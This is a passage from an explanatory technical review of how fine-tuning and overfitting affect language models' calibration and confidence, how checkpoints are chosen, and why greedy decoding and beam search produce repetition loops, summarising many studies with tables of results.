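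Fine-tuning also raised confidence in languages that were absent from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. The models seem to have learned a general tendency to concentrate their probabilities, which transferred to Yoruba more easily than any new ability to answer correctly.

### Long answers and reasoning models

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) studied long written answers rather than single-letter ones. Their benchmark contains 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to science and mathematics questions. The questions come from seven datasets, 250 from each, ranging from simple word problems to GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions designed to be hard to look up. Responses averaged 286 tokens on one set of word problems and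 2,403 on GPQA.

Müller and colleagues first repeated the GPT-4 report's analysis of answer letters with base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four of the datasets. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception. They call this pattern polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence, which rescaling can often repair, because fully polarized scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

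Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarized. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some probability on several options, and their calibration was close to that of base models or better. Müller and colleagues observed that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 examined several options first. They attribute this to differences in training, but the developers have not disclosed enough to test this. The result for Qwen3 may not hold generally. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs between 0.17 and 0.30 for three smaller Qwen3 models on commonsense questions, and the smallest gave most of its answers a probability near 1.

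For the long answers themselves, Müller and colleagues compared four measures of confidence in instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Only answer consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same conclusion, rose and fell with accuracy. Stated confidence, P(True) and a score built from token probabilities did not. This result isn't directly comparable to the less favorable finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that fine-tuned models are often overconfident in the semantic sense, because the two studies measured different things. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong, so each sample could give only one of two answers. They also summarized each calibration curve by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even for a model whose accuracy was always 20 points below its confidence.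 They describe the curves themselves as well aligned too, but they included no base models in this part of the study, so it can't show how much fine-tuning reduces semantic calibration.

### Does supervised fine-tuning do the damage?

The multilingual results suggest that SFT alone can harm calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that the SFT version of Mistral 7B was far better calibrated than the DPO version. The choice of model may explain part of this disagreement. In the multilingual study, SFT harmed Mistral 7B less than the other models, and Mistral's instruction-tuned models did not show the polarization that Müller and colleagues found in other models. Evidence from Mistral models may therefore understate how much SFT harms calibration in other families.

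The choice of fine-tuning data also affects calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on equal amounts of data from two datasets. Alpaca is a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by thousands of volunteers. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on the names of entities in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU. Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original, but further passes reversed the gain.

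Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the data is. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters and OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. Their explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in who wrote them, in style and in quality, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The training method made a clearer difference. LoRA gave better calibration than full fine-tuning on all three tasks, and with LoRA, additional passes over the data changed ECE by only about 0.001. Since LoRA restricts how far the weights can move, this suggests that the harm comes from fitting the small dataset closely.

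The quantity of data seems to matter less. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models, three tasks and 12 measures of confidence, or 216 combinations. It reports that changing the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of them. When the researchers kept the number of training steps equal by repeating smaller datasets more often, the difference was significant in only 13.

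The same paper's headline result, that calibration got worse after SFT in 112 combinations of model, task and confidence score and better in 104, is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, tests how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, which is discrimination rather than calibration. The nearly even split may also be an artifact of how the scores were oriented. Some of the 12 scores, such as token entropy, are high when a model is uncertain, and their changes are nearly equal and opposite to those for token probability. For BART, a small model, on question answering, the change was +0.626 for token probability and −0.638 for token entropy. This would happen if the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence. Average token probability has no such ambiguity, and it ranked outputs better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task.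 Four of the five declines were in mathematics.

Answer format probably explains more of the disagreement. SFT on general instructions trains a model to reproduce long responses, but the test then measures its confidence in a single-letter answer, a format this training hardly covered. If the training examples are questions like those in the test and the answer is the only target, cross-entropy directly trains the probability that the test measures. Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3 models this way on 500 commonsense questions, and ECE for the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.21 to 0.09. It also fell on a related dataset outside the training data. But their starting models were already overconfident and appear to be Qwen's post-trained releases, so the result shows that SFT can repair poor calibration but doesn't show that it would preserve a base model's calibration.

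Even with a matching format, calibration after fine-tuning depends on how much of the training data the model already knew. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could answer them before training, then built six equal-sized training sets with different proportions of known and unknown answers. The more known answers a set contained, the worse the model's calibration after training. With known answers, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but confidence kept climbing, until it averaged above 85% even for wrong answers. With unknown answers, accuracy and confidence rose together.

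This fits the way cross-entropy works. Once a model gives the right answer, the loss can still fall if the probability of that answer rises from 0.8 to 0.99. If the model already answers the training questions correctly, it makes few mistakes for which the loss would penalize the extra confidence. But removing known examples does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang, Shi and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

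### What later stages add

Comparisons of SFT with later stages have a similar problem with starting points. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with three methods. The model's average ECE over seven tasks was 0.163 at the start, 0.034 after SFT, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards each answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same question. Xie, Liu and Yao write in the abstract that DPO and GRPO "degraded" the reliability of confidence, but both lowered ECE, mainly because accuracy rose. Neither removed the model's existing overconfidence. Since Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show how much that stage worsens calibration in a model that is still calibrated.

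Older experiments with RLHF gave mixed results. According to *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF made base LLaMA slightly better calibrated on MMLU, lowering the mean squared calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0162, but it raised the error of an instruction-tuned model from 0.0081 to 0.0102. Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did little further harm to the calibration of a model already fine-tuned on Alpaca, but they used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and LoRA had also limited the harm from SFT.

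Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models used in RLHF tend to favor responses that express high confidence, regardless of their quality. Preference tuning with these reward models is therefore likely to make a language model sound more certain.

The experiments don't support a fixed loss of calibration at each stage. SFT can cause much of the loss by itself, as it did in Gemma 2 2B, but it can also leave calibration nearly intact or improve it. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning have no comparable tendency to correct overconfidence. The best evidence that they make a calibrated model overconfident is the single Mistral-7B comparison.

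### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so always guessing maximizes the expected score. If developers choose their training methods by benchmark results, they will favor models that guess.

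Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p > k / (1 + k). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above a probability of 0.5, and a penalty of three points raises the threshold to 0.75.

The argument is a better explanation of why models rarely abstain than of their token probabilities. A model can answer every question and still assign a probability of only 0.3 to a guess. On MMLU, every model has to choose a letter, so abstention can't explain the difference in calibration between base and instruction-tuned models.

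The link to token probabilities is stronger when training uses the same scoring, as RLVR often does. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A calibrated model that samples them in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while a model that always gives the first answer scores 0.60, so the reward favors sharpening.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept the argument about guessing but propose that benchmarks keep their current scoring and report calibration alongside it. This is compatible with adding a penalty for wrong answers. The small Qwen2.5 models in the study by Ghosh and colleagues made inconsistent choices, which suggests that stating a penalty only in a test's instructions may not be enough. But those models had not been trained under such a rule, and Kalai and colleagues expect the benefit to come from developers changing their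 training in response to the new scores.

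## What does overfitting do to a model's confidence?

Overfitting tends to make a language model more confident on new text without making it right more often. A model overfits when further training lowers its loss on the training examples but raises it on new ones. The loss on new examples often starts to rise while accuracy is stable or still improving. Wang, Shi and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they trained a model on answers that matched the model's prior knowledge. Its confidence kept rising after its accuracy had leveled off.

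### How the logit gap grows

For one position in a training text, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of token j is

dL/duⱼ = p(j) − y(j)

where p(j) is the model's probability for that token, and y(j) is 1 for the token that the text contains and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it raises the recorded token's logit and lowers all the others. The slope for the recorded token is −0.2 when its probability is 0.8 and −0.01 when its probability is 0.99. It never reaches zero, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1.

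A long context, such as a mathematics problem plus the first forty words of its solution, usually appears only once in a fine-tuning set, so it has one recorded continuation even if another writer would have continued differently. If the same context appeared many times with different continuations, training would move the model's probabilities toward the actual frequencies, such as 0.7 for a token that follows 70% of the time. Having only one continuation does little harm on the first pass through the data, because each example is new to the model. On later passes the model trains on the same continuation again, and giving it a higher probability always lowers the loss.

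Take a model that chooses between two options. It ranks the recorded option first in every training example, and on new data its favored option is right 90% of the time. If the gap between the two logits is g in every case, then

training loss = ln(1 + e^(−g))

test loss = ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 0.1g

The extra term comes from the 10% of new cases in which the other option is right, each of which costs g nats more.

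| Logit gap | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.37 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 90% |

Test loss is lowest at a logit gap of about 2.2, where the model's confidence is 0.9 and it is calibrated. Beyond that, each additional unit of gap adds at most 0.1 nats to the test loss, and the expected calibration error (ECE) approaches 0.10, the model's error rate. Widening the gap only sharpens the distribution and never changes the ranking of the options. Going from a gap of 2 to a gap of 10 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2.

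The gap grows more slowly as it widens, because the slope at a gap of 10 is about 2,600 times smaller than at a gap of 2. A higher learning rate, more epochs (passes through the data), or an optimizer from the Adam family can offset this slowdown. Adam optimizers, the usual choice for fine-tuning, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. The example assumes that the gap is equally wide on training data and new data. In a real model, the increase on training data partly carries over to new data, because the same weights process both.

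### Loss and accuracy come apart

Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017 in a 110-layer image classifier trained to sort pictures into 100 classes. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test loss both immediately dropped. Test loss then rose, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They gave the explanation above, that after a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. They also found that increasing weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

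*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reported a similar result for language models. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs raised both their reward-model scores and their ratings from human judges, so OpenAI chose its final supervised fine-tuned models by reward-model score. The judges rated finished responses, so they would not have noticed a change in the models' probabilities unless it also changed the text.

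Accuracy can rise along with the loss because accuracy depends only on whether the right option has a lower loss than the wrong ones. Suppose the loss on the right option of a multiple-choice question rises from 2.0 to 3.0 nats while the loss on the best wrong option rises from 2.5 to 4.5. The model gives the right option a lower probability than before, but that option's lead has grown from 0.5 to 1.5 nats. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this pattern in ordinary language models during pretraining. After validation loss began to rise, the average lead of the right option kept growing and benchmark scores often kept improving.

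The paper takes the growing lead as a sign that the models were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rising accuracy supports this, but a growing lead alone is not evidence of it. In the two-option example, accuracy stays the same while the right option's average lead, 0.8g, grows from 1.6 to 8 nats as the gap g widens.

### Over-memorization

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this stage of fine-tuning in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They use "over-memorization" to describe a model that has memorized its training data so thoroughly that its test perplexity is high, although its test accuracy remains good. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, which contains math problems and solutions derived from the training data of the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks.

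At high learning rates, perplexity on the GSM8K test solutions fell at first and then rose steeply, but accuracy hardly changed. Low learning rates only delayed the rise. At a rate ten times lower, test perplexity reached 16 after 20 epochs, and accuracy was still above 70%. Full fine-tuning reached this stage earlier than LoRA, and perplexity rose more steeply in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones.

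The same thing happened on GPQA, where the researchers trained on 300 of the questions and tested on the rest. It also happened on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for which they trained on 10,000 examples of code.

| Epoch | GPQA: perplexity | GPQA: accuracy | HumanEval: perplexity | HumanEval: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 5.4% | 1.66 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 4.51 | 21.6% | 1.82 | 47.0% |
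| 4 | 7.47 | 22.3% | 2.13 | 48.2% |
| 6 | 14.77 | 25.0% | 2.58 | 50.6% |
| 8 | 30.08 | 23.0% | 3.26 | 48.2% |
| 10 | 40.53 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 50.6% |

The HumanEval results are more convincing than the GPQA results. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and no checkpoint did better than that. The model may only have learned to give its answer in the expected format. If so, it had no real ability on GPQA that over-memorization could damage.

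Open-ended writing gave a result similar to OpenAI's. When a model was trained on 10,000 general instructions, its perplexity rose from a low of 2.90 at epoch 1 to 6.67 by epoch 6. Over the same period, its win rate against a reference model improved from 5.9% to 11.6%, as judged by GPT-4o with a correction for length.

A model with high perplexity can still produce good solutions, because perplexity measures the probability of one reference solution, and a mathematics problem usually has several valid ones. Ruan and colleagues found that the tokens with high perplexity were largely the same in normal and over-memorized models, but their perplexity was much higher in the over-memorized models. A growing logit gap would produce this pattern, because the same tokens remain the most probable while the alternatives become less probable.

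### Epoch 3 and epoch 10

Ruan and colleagues compared two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the same LoRA run on MetaMathQA to find out what accuracy on familiar problems doesn't show. The epoch 10 checkpoint had about four and a half times the test perplexity of the epoch 3 checkpoint.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH accuracy | 28.9% | 28.5% |
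| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Mean accuracy on six out-of-distribution sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Variety of meaning (higher is more varied) | 9.1 | 6.6 |

The six out-of-distribution sets contain mathematics and science questions from sources other than the training data. Accuracy fell on five sets and rose on one. About half of the average decline comes from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so many responses probably contained no usable answer. Without this set, average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.4%.

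For the third row of the table, the researchers added a neutral opening to the prompt, such as a sentence about working through the problem step by step, and averaged the results over four versions. The additions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the epoch-3 model and 4.0 for the epoch-10 model. These differences are small for a comparison of two checkpoints, because GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and an accuracy near 75% therefore has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

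The loss of variety is clearer. It appeared in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the score for variety of meaning fell by about half. The researchers also sampled several answers per problem from the Llama checkpoints at a temperature of 1. The epoch-3 model's single answers were slightly less accurate than the epoch-10 model's, but its pass@k was higher whenever k was at least 3. It also did better when a reward model picked the best answer from each set of samples. Raising the epoch-10 model's temperature to as much as 2 did not close that gap.

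The increase in ECE is consistent with growing overconfidence, but it relies on a crude measure of confidence, the average token probability over a whole generated solution. Most tokens are easy to predict, so this average can be high even when the final answer is doubtful, and training does not tie it to the chance that the answer is correct. Still, token probabilities rose without a matching gain in accuracy, and most of the epoch-10 model's solutions had an average token probability above 0.9.

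Memorization also reduces privacy. An attacker who uses only the model's loss to guess whether an example was in the training set would achieve an AUROC of 0.585 against the epoch-3 model and 0.722 against the epoch-10 model.

### Two remedies

Early checkpoints kept more variety and did better on unfamiliar problems, while late ones were slightly better on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues tried to combine these advantages by averaging the changes that training had made to the weights by epochs 3 and 10:

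θ_merged = θ_base + ½(Δ₃ + Δ₁₀)

This needs no further training. Their other remedy changes the loss itself, multiplying each token's cross-entropy by one minus the token's current probability:

L = Σ (1 − pₜ) × (−ln pₜ)

The weight is small when the model is already confident. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the weight makes the slope of the loss at least 50 times smaller than in ordinary SFT. The loss is still lowest at complete certainty, so reweighting slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it.

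| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Six out-of-distribution sets | The same without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, epoch 3 | 75.6% | 28.9% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| SFT, epoch 10 | 76.4% | 28.5% | 58.1% | 67.4% |
| SFT, merged | 78.5% | 31.4% | 61.4% | 70.0% |
| Reweighted, epoch 3 | 76.7% | 29.2% | 60.2% | 68.8% |
| Reweighted, epoch 10 | 76.4% | 29.6% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Reweighted, merged | 77.1% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% |

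Merging helped more than reweighting. The merged SFT model did better than both of its source models on GSM8K, MATH and the out-of-distribution average, whether or not that average included MMLU. Reweighting mainly prevented the decline between epochs 3 and 10. It more than halved perplexity at epoch 10, and pass@k rose between those epochs instead of falling as it did with ordinary SFT. Merging the two reweighted checkpoints gave the best pass@10. These tests measure accuracy, perplexity and variety, so they don't show how much either remedy improves calibration.

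### When more epochs increase pass@k

The effect of overfitting on pass@k depends on the task. It was harmful in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), which fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give answers without reasoning. With each additional epoch, accuracy on single answers rose, but pass@k fell for every k of 256 or more. The model became more likely to give its top answer and, on problems where that answer was wrong, less likely to give the right one even once in k attempts.

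Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite for long chains of thought. They trained each model for 51,200 updates, either in a single pass through 51,200 examples or in many passes through fewer. With more epochs, Olmo3-7B, an open model, showed the usual signs of overfitting: training loss near zero, rising validation loss and falling entropy on validation text. But its average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and GPQA rose from 17.2% after one epoch to 38.8% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. The share of problems it solved at least once in 4 or 16 attempts rose from 40.1% to 73.7%.

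Much of this gain probably came from models finishing more of their responses. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response has no answer to mark. Finishing more responses can raise pass@k even if the responses are less varied. On GSM8K, the epoch-3 model already solved three quarters of the problems, so there was much less to gain this way.

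Accuracy stopped improving with more epochs at about the point where a model could predict almost every token of its training examples. Olmo3-7B's accuracy then stayed level up to 128 epochs, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 29.1% at 8 epochs to 12.4% at 128. Because the number of updates was fixed, runs with more epochs used fewer examples, which may partly explain the decline.

### Confidence scores between epochs and seeds

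*Confident in a Confidence Score* measured models' prediction-rejection ratio after each of ten epochs of SFT. The ratio is 1 when confidence ranks outputs perfectly by quality and 0 when the ranking is random. It fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. For average token probability, which avoids the problem of how the scores were oriented, the largest drop was 0.200, in Gemma 2 2B on question answering. These figures partly reflect chance because they are the largest declines over the ten epochs.

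Differences between random seeds were also large. When Gemma 2 9B learned to translate from English to Afrikaans, the ranking by average token probability improved by a mean of only 0.019 between the first epoch and the end of training, with a standard deviation of 0.159 across three seeds. A single training run could therefore have shown a clear improvement or a clear decline.

Average token probabilities tended to rise during training. From one epoch to the next, they rose for 51% to 68% of test outputs, depending on the model and task, and the effect accumulated over many epochs. In question answering and mathematics, most of the outputs with higher confidence were no better than before, though an answer that was already correct could not improve. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, where confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of outputs between the first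 epoch and the end of training. A confidence threshold for sending doubtful answers to a person may therefore need adjusting whenever the checkpoint changes.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers often keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the highest validation accuracy. Ruan and colleagues compared these two rules for LoRA and PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the most important directions in the original weights. The validation problems came from MetaMathQA.

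| Method and rule | Epoch chosen | GSM8K and MATH | Out-of-distribution sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| LoRA, highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| LoRA, best out-of-distribution accuracy | 1 | 51.3% | 71.3% |
| PiSSA, lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA, highest validation accuracy | 10 | 51.4% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA, best out-of-distribution accuracy | 1 | 48.6% | 68.0% |

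The out-of-distribution averages are close to the earlier averages without MMLU, so this table probably excludes it. Selecting by validation perplexity gives a LoRA model that is 1.3 points worse on familiar problems but 2.7 points better on unfamiliar ones. For PiSSA, the selected model is about 3 points worse on familiar problems and no better on unfamiliar ones.

Validation loss can rise because a model ranks the options worse or because it has become overconfident in the same ranking. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these causes, although raising the temperature can correct only the overconfidence. The loss can also be high because the model prefers a different route from the valid solution it is scored on. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss can therefore discard later gains in accuracy, as it would have for InstructGPT.

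Those gains are not guaranteed. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from commercial customers. Validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Further training did not improve output quality and weakened the models' ability to follow general instructions. Validation loss was more useful for comparing one-epoch runs of the same model that differed only in learning rate and batch size. In those runs, lower loss went with higher quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88.

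Validation accuracy depends only on whether the final answer is right. It stays the same when confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.9999 or when alternatives to the most likely answer disappear, so it can't be used to detect overconfidence or lost variety. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the most accurate checkpoint whose perplexity is within an acceptable range, and training for only one to four epochs. That epoch limit would have been wrong for the long chains of thought that Kopiczko and colleagues studied. Selecting by both accuracy and perplexity applies more widely, but it still relies on validation examples that resemble the training data. With PiSSA, epoch 1 scored about 2.5 points higher on unfamiliar problems than the checkpoint chosen by either measure.

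## Why does choosing the most probable text lead to repetition?

Greedy decoding and beam search often end in loops because the most probable long text is very unlike the text a model usually samples, and because in most language models each repetition makes the next one more likely. This matters for fine-tuned models because sharpening makes ordinary sampling more like greedy decoding. Sharpening alone doesn't create a loop, since greedy output depends only on which tokens rank highest, and sharpening doesn't change that ranking.

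### The most probable text is not a typical one

No program can find the most probable text by listing every candidate, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more texts of 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Greedy decoding and beam search are approximations. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "B" 0.4, and the most probable second token has a probability of 0.3 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". Greedy decoding picks "A" and ends with a text of probability 0.18. Beam search with two partial texts also keeps "B" and finds the more probable text, with a probability of 0.36.

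Even a perfect search would return a strange result. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰. Any given sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, so all heads is more probable by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)⁴⁰ = 1.5⁴⁰ ≈ 11 million

But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and only one has 100. About 97% of the time, the coin lands heads between 50 and 70 times, and in practice nobody will ever see all heads.

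If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sequence of 100 tosses with 60 heads has an average negative log-probability of 0.673 nats per toss, which equals the coin's entropy. A sequence of all heads averages 0.511 nats. Similarly, text sampled from a model usually has an average negative log-probability close to the model's entropy, and a text with a much lower value is atypical even though it is more probable. Low temperatures make such atypical texts more likely to be sampled. At a temperature of 0.1, the coin would land heads 98% of the time.

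### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search that always finds a model's most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one it has found. They tested it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. Beam search, keeping ten partial translations at a time, scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Exact search scored 2.1, because the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search's output stayed usable because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

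An empty translation needs only one token, the end-of-text marker, while the probability of a long translation is the product of many token probabilities. If each token of a 40-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. An empty translation with a probability of one in a million would be more probable, although sampling would almost never produce it. This fits the finding that the most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

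Stahlberg and Byrne considered this a serious error in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed the problem more to searching for the single most probable translation. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. Depending on the model and test set, 3% to 33% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had only about 1.2 per 1,000 samples. The samples also matched the length and word statistics of human translations better than beam search did. For test sentences in Nepali and Sinhala, 1,000 samples together covered less than 1% of the probability, so no single translation could represent what the model had learned.

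Single random samples still scored lower than beam search translations, averaging 22.4 on the test sets on METEOR, another measure of overlap, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz reached 28.8 by drawing 30 samples and choosing the one most similar to the others, which favors a typical translation over the most probable one.

### Loops in GPT-2

Decoding methods that seek the most probable text produced loops in open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

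| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Text from greedy decoding had far lower perplexity under GPT-2 than human text. Beam search produced text with slightly lower perplexity still, but with fewer loops. Wider beams reduced the number of loops further, largely because they produced shorter texts. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to end the text immediately, much as the translation models did.

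Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human text has a low probability because people avoid stating the obvious. That may contribute, but typical sequences can be far less probable than the mode without any such cause, as in the coin example. That example doesn't explain the loops in text, though, because coin tosses are independent, while a language model conditions on the earlier text and could in principle learn to avoid repeating it.

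### What keeps a loop going

Once a sentence has appeared in the text, a model becomes more likely to repeat it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the previous one. They then gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, and the average token probability kept rising with each repetition until it leveled off. The probability rose even for strings of random tokens, but it rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the sentences greedy decoding tends to write.

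Newer models have the same tendency. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the median log-odds of continuing the repetition ranged from 6 to 18 across models. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 99.8%.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether this self-reinforcement causes loops. They fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that pushed the probability of each repetition below that of the one before. Loops became much rarer and perplexity did not get worse. This is good evidence that self-reinforcement sustains loops, but it doesn't explain how they start or why models learn the tendency from text with so few repeated sentences.

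### Where the copying comes from

One possible source of repetition is a circuit that copies earlier text. An attention head is a part of a model that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads that complete patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they make "B" more probable. This helps with names and quotations, but it would also strengthen a loop of repeated text.

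Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that such copying is probably only part of the cause. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a base model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences, and greedy decoding led to repetition in 82% of cases. To compare these natural loops with copying, they put two copies of each repeated passage into the prompt, which led the model to copy it. The model's confidence was high from the first cycle in the natural loops, whereas with the copied prompts it started low and rose quickly. Two attention heads that supported copying reached their maximum about two cycles later in the natural loops, when there was already something to copy. Some other heads were important in only one of the two conditions.

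The difference in initial confidence is hard to interpret because the copied passages were missing the text that originally preceded them. The late activation of the copying heads is stronger evidence that they sustain natural loops more than they start them. Evidence from individual neurons is also mixed. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that neurons linked to repetition were in similar layers to the copying heads in Gemma-2B, but that the layers did not align strongly in a Pythia or a Llama model.

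Another explanation is repetition in the training data. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation between repetition in training text and in generated text. Training that stopped the model from attending to repeated words greatly reduced repetition in its output, though it could raise perplexity. According to the paper, several other remedies work mainly because they penalize repetition in the data.

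Rare loops in the training data could be enough to cause repetition. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats a sentence endlessly, and in all the others a sentence has a 1% chance of following itself. After one repetition, the odds that the document is an endless loop are only about 1 to 10. After two they are 10 to 1, and after three 1,000 to 1. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore soon assign a probability close to 1 to another repetition. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by making one in 1,000 training examples a pure loop in an artificial task. The model's probability of continuing a loop climbed toward 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

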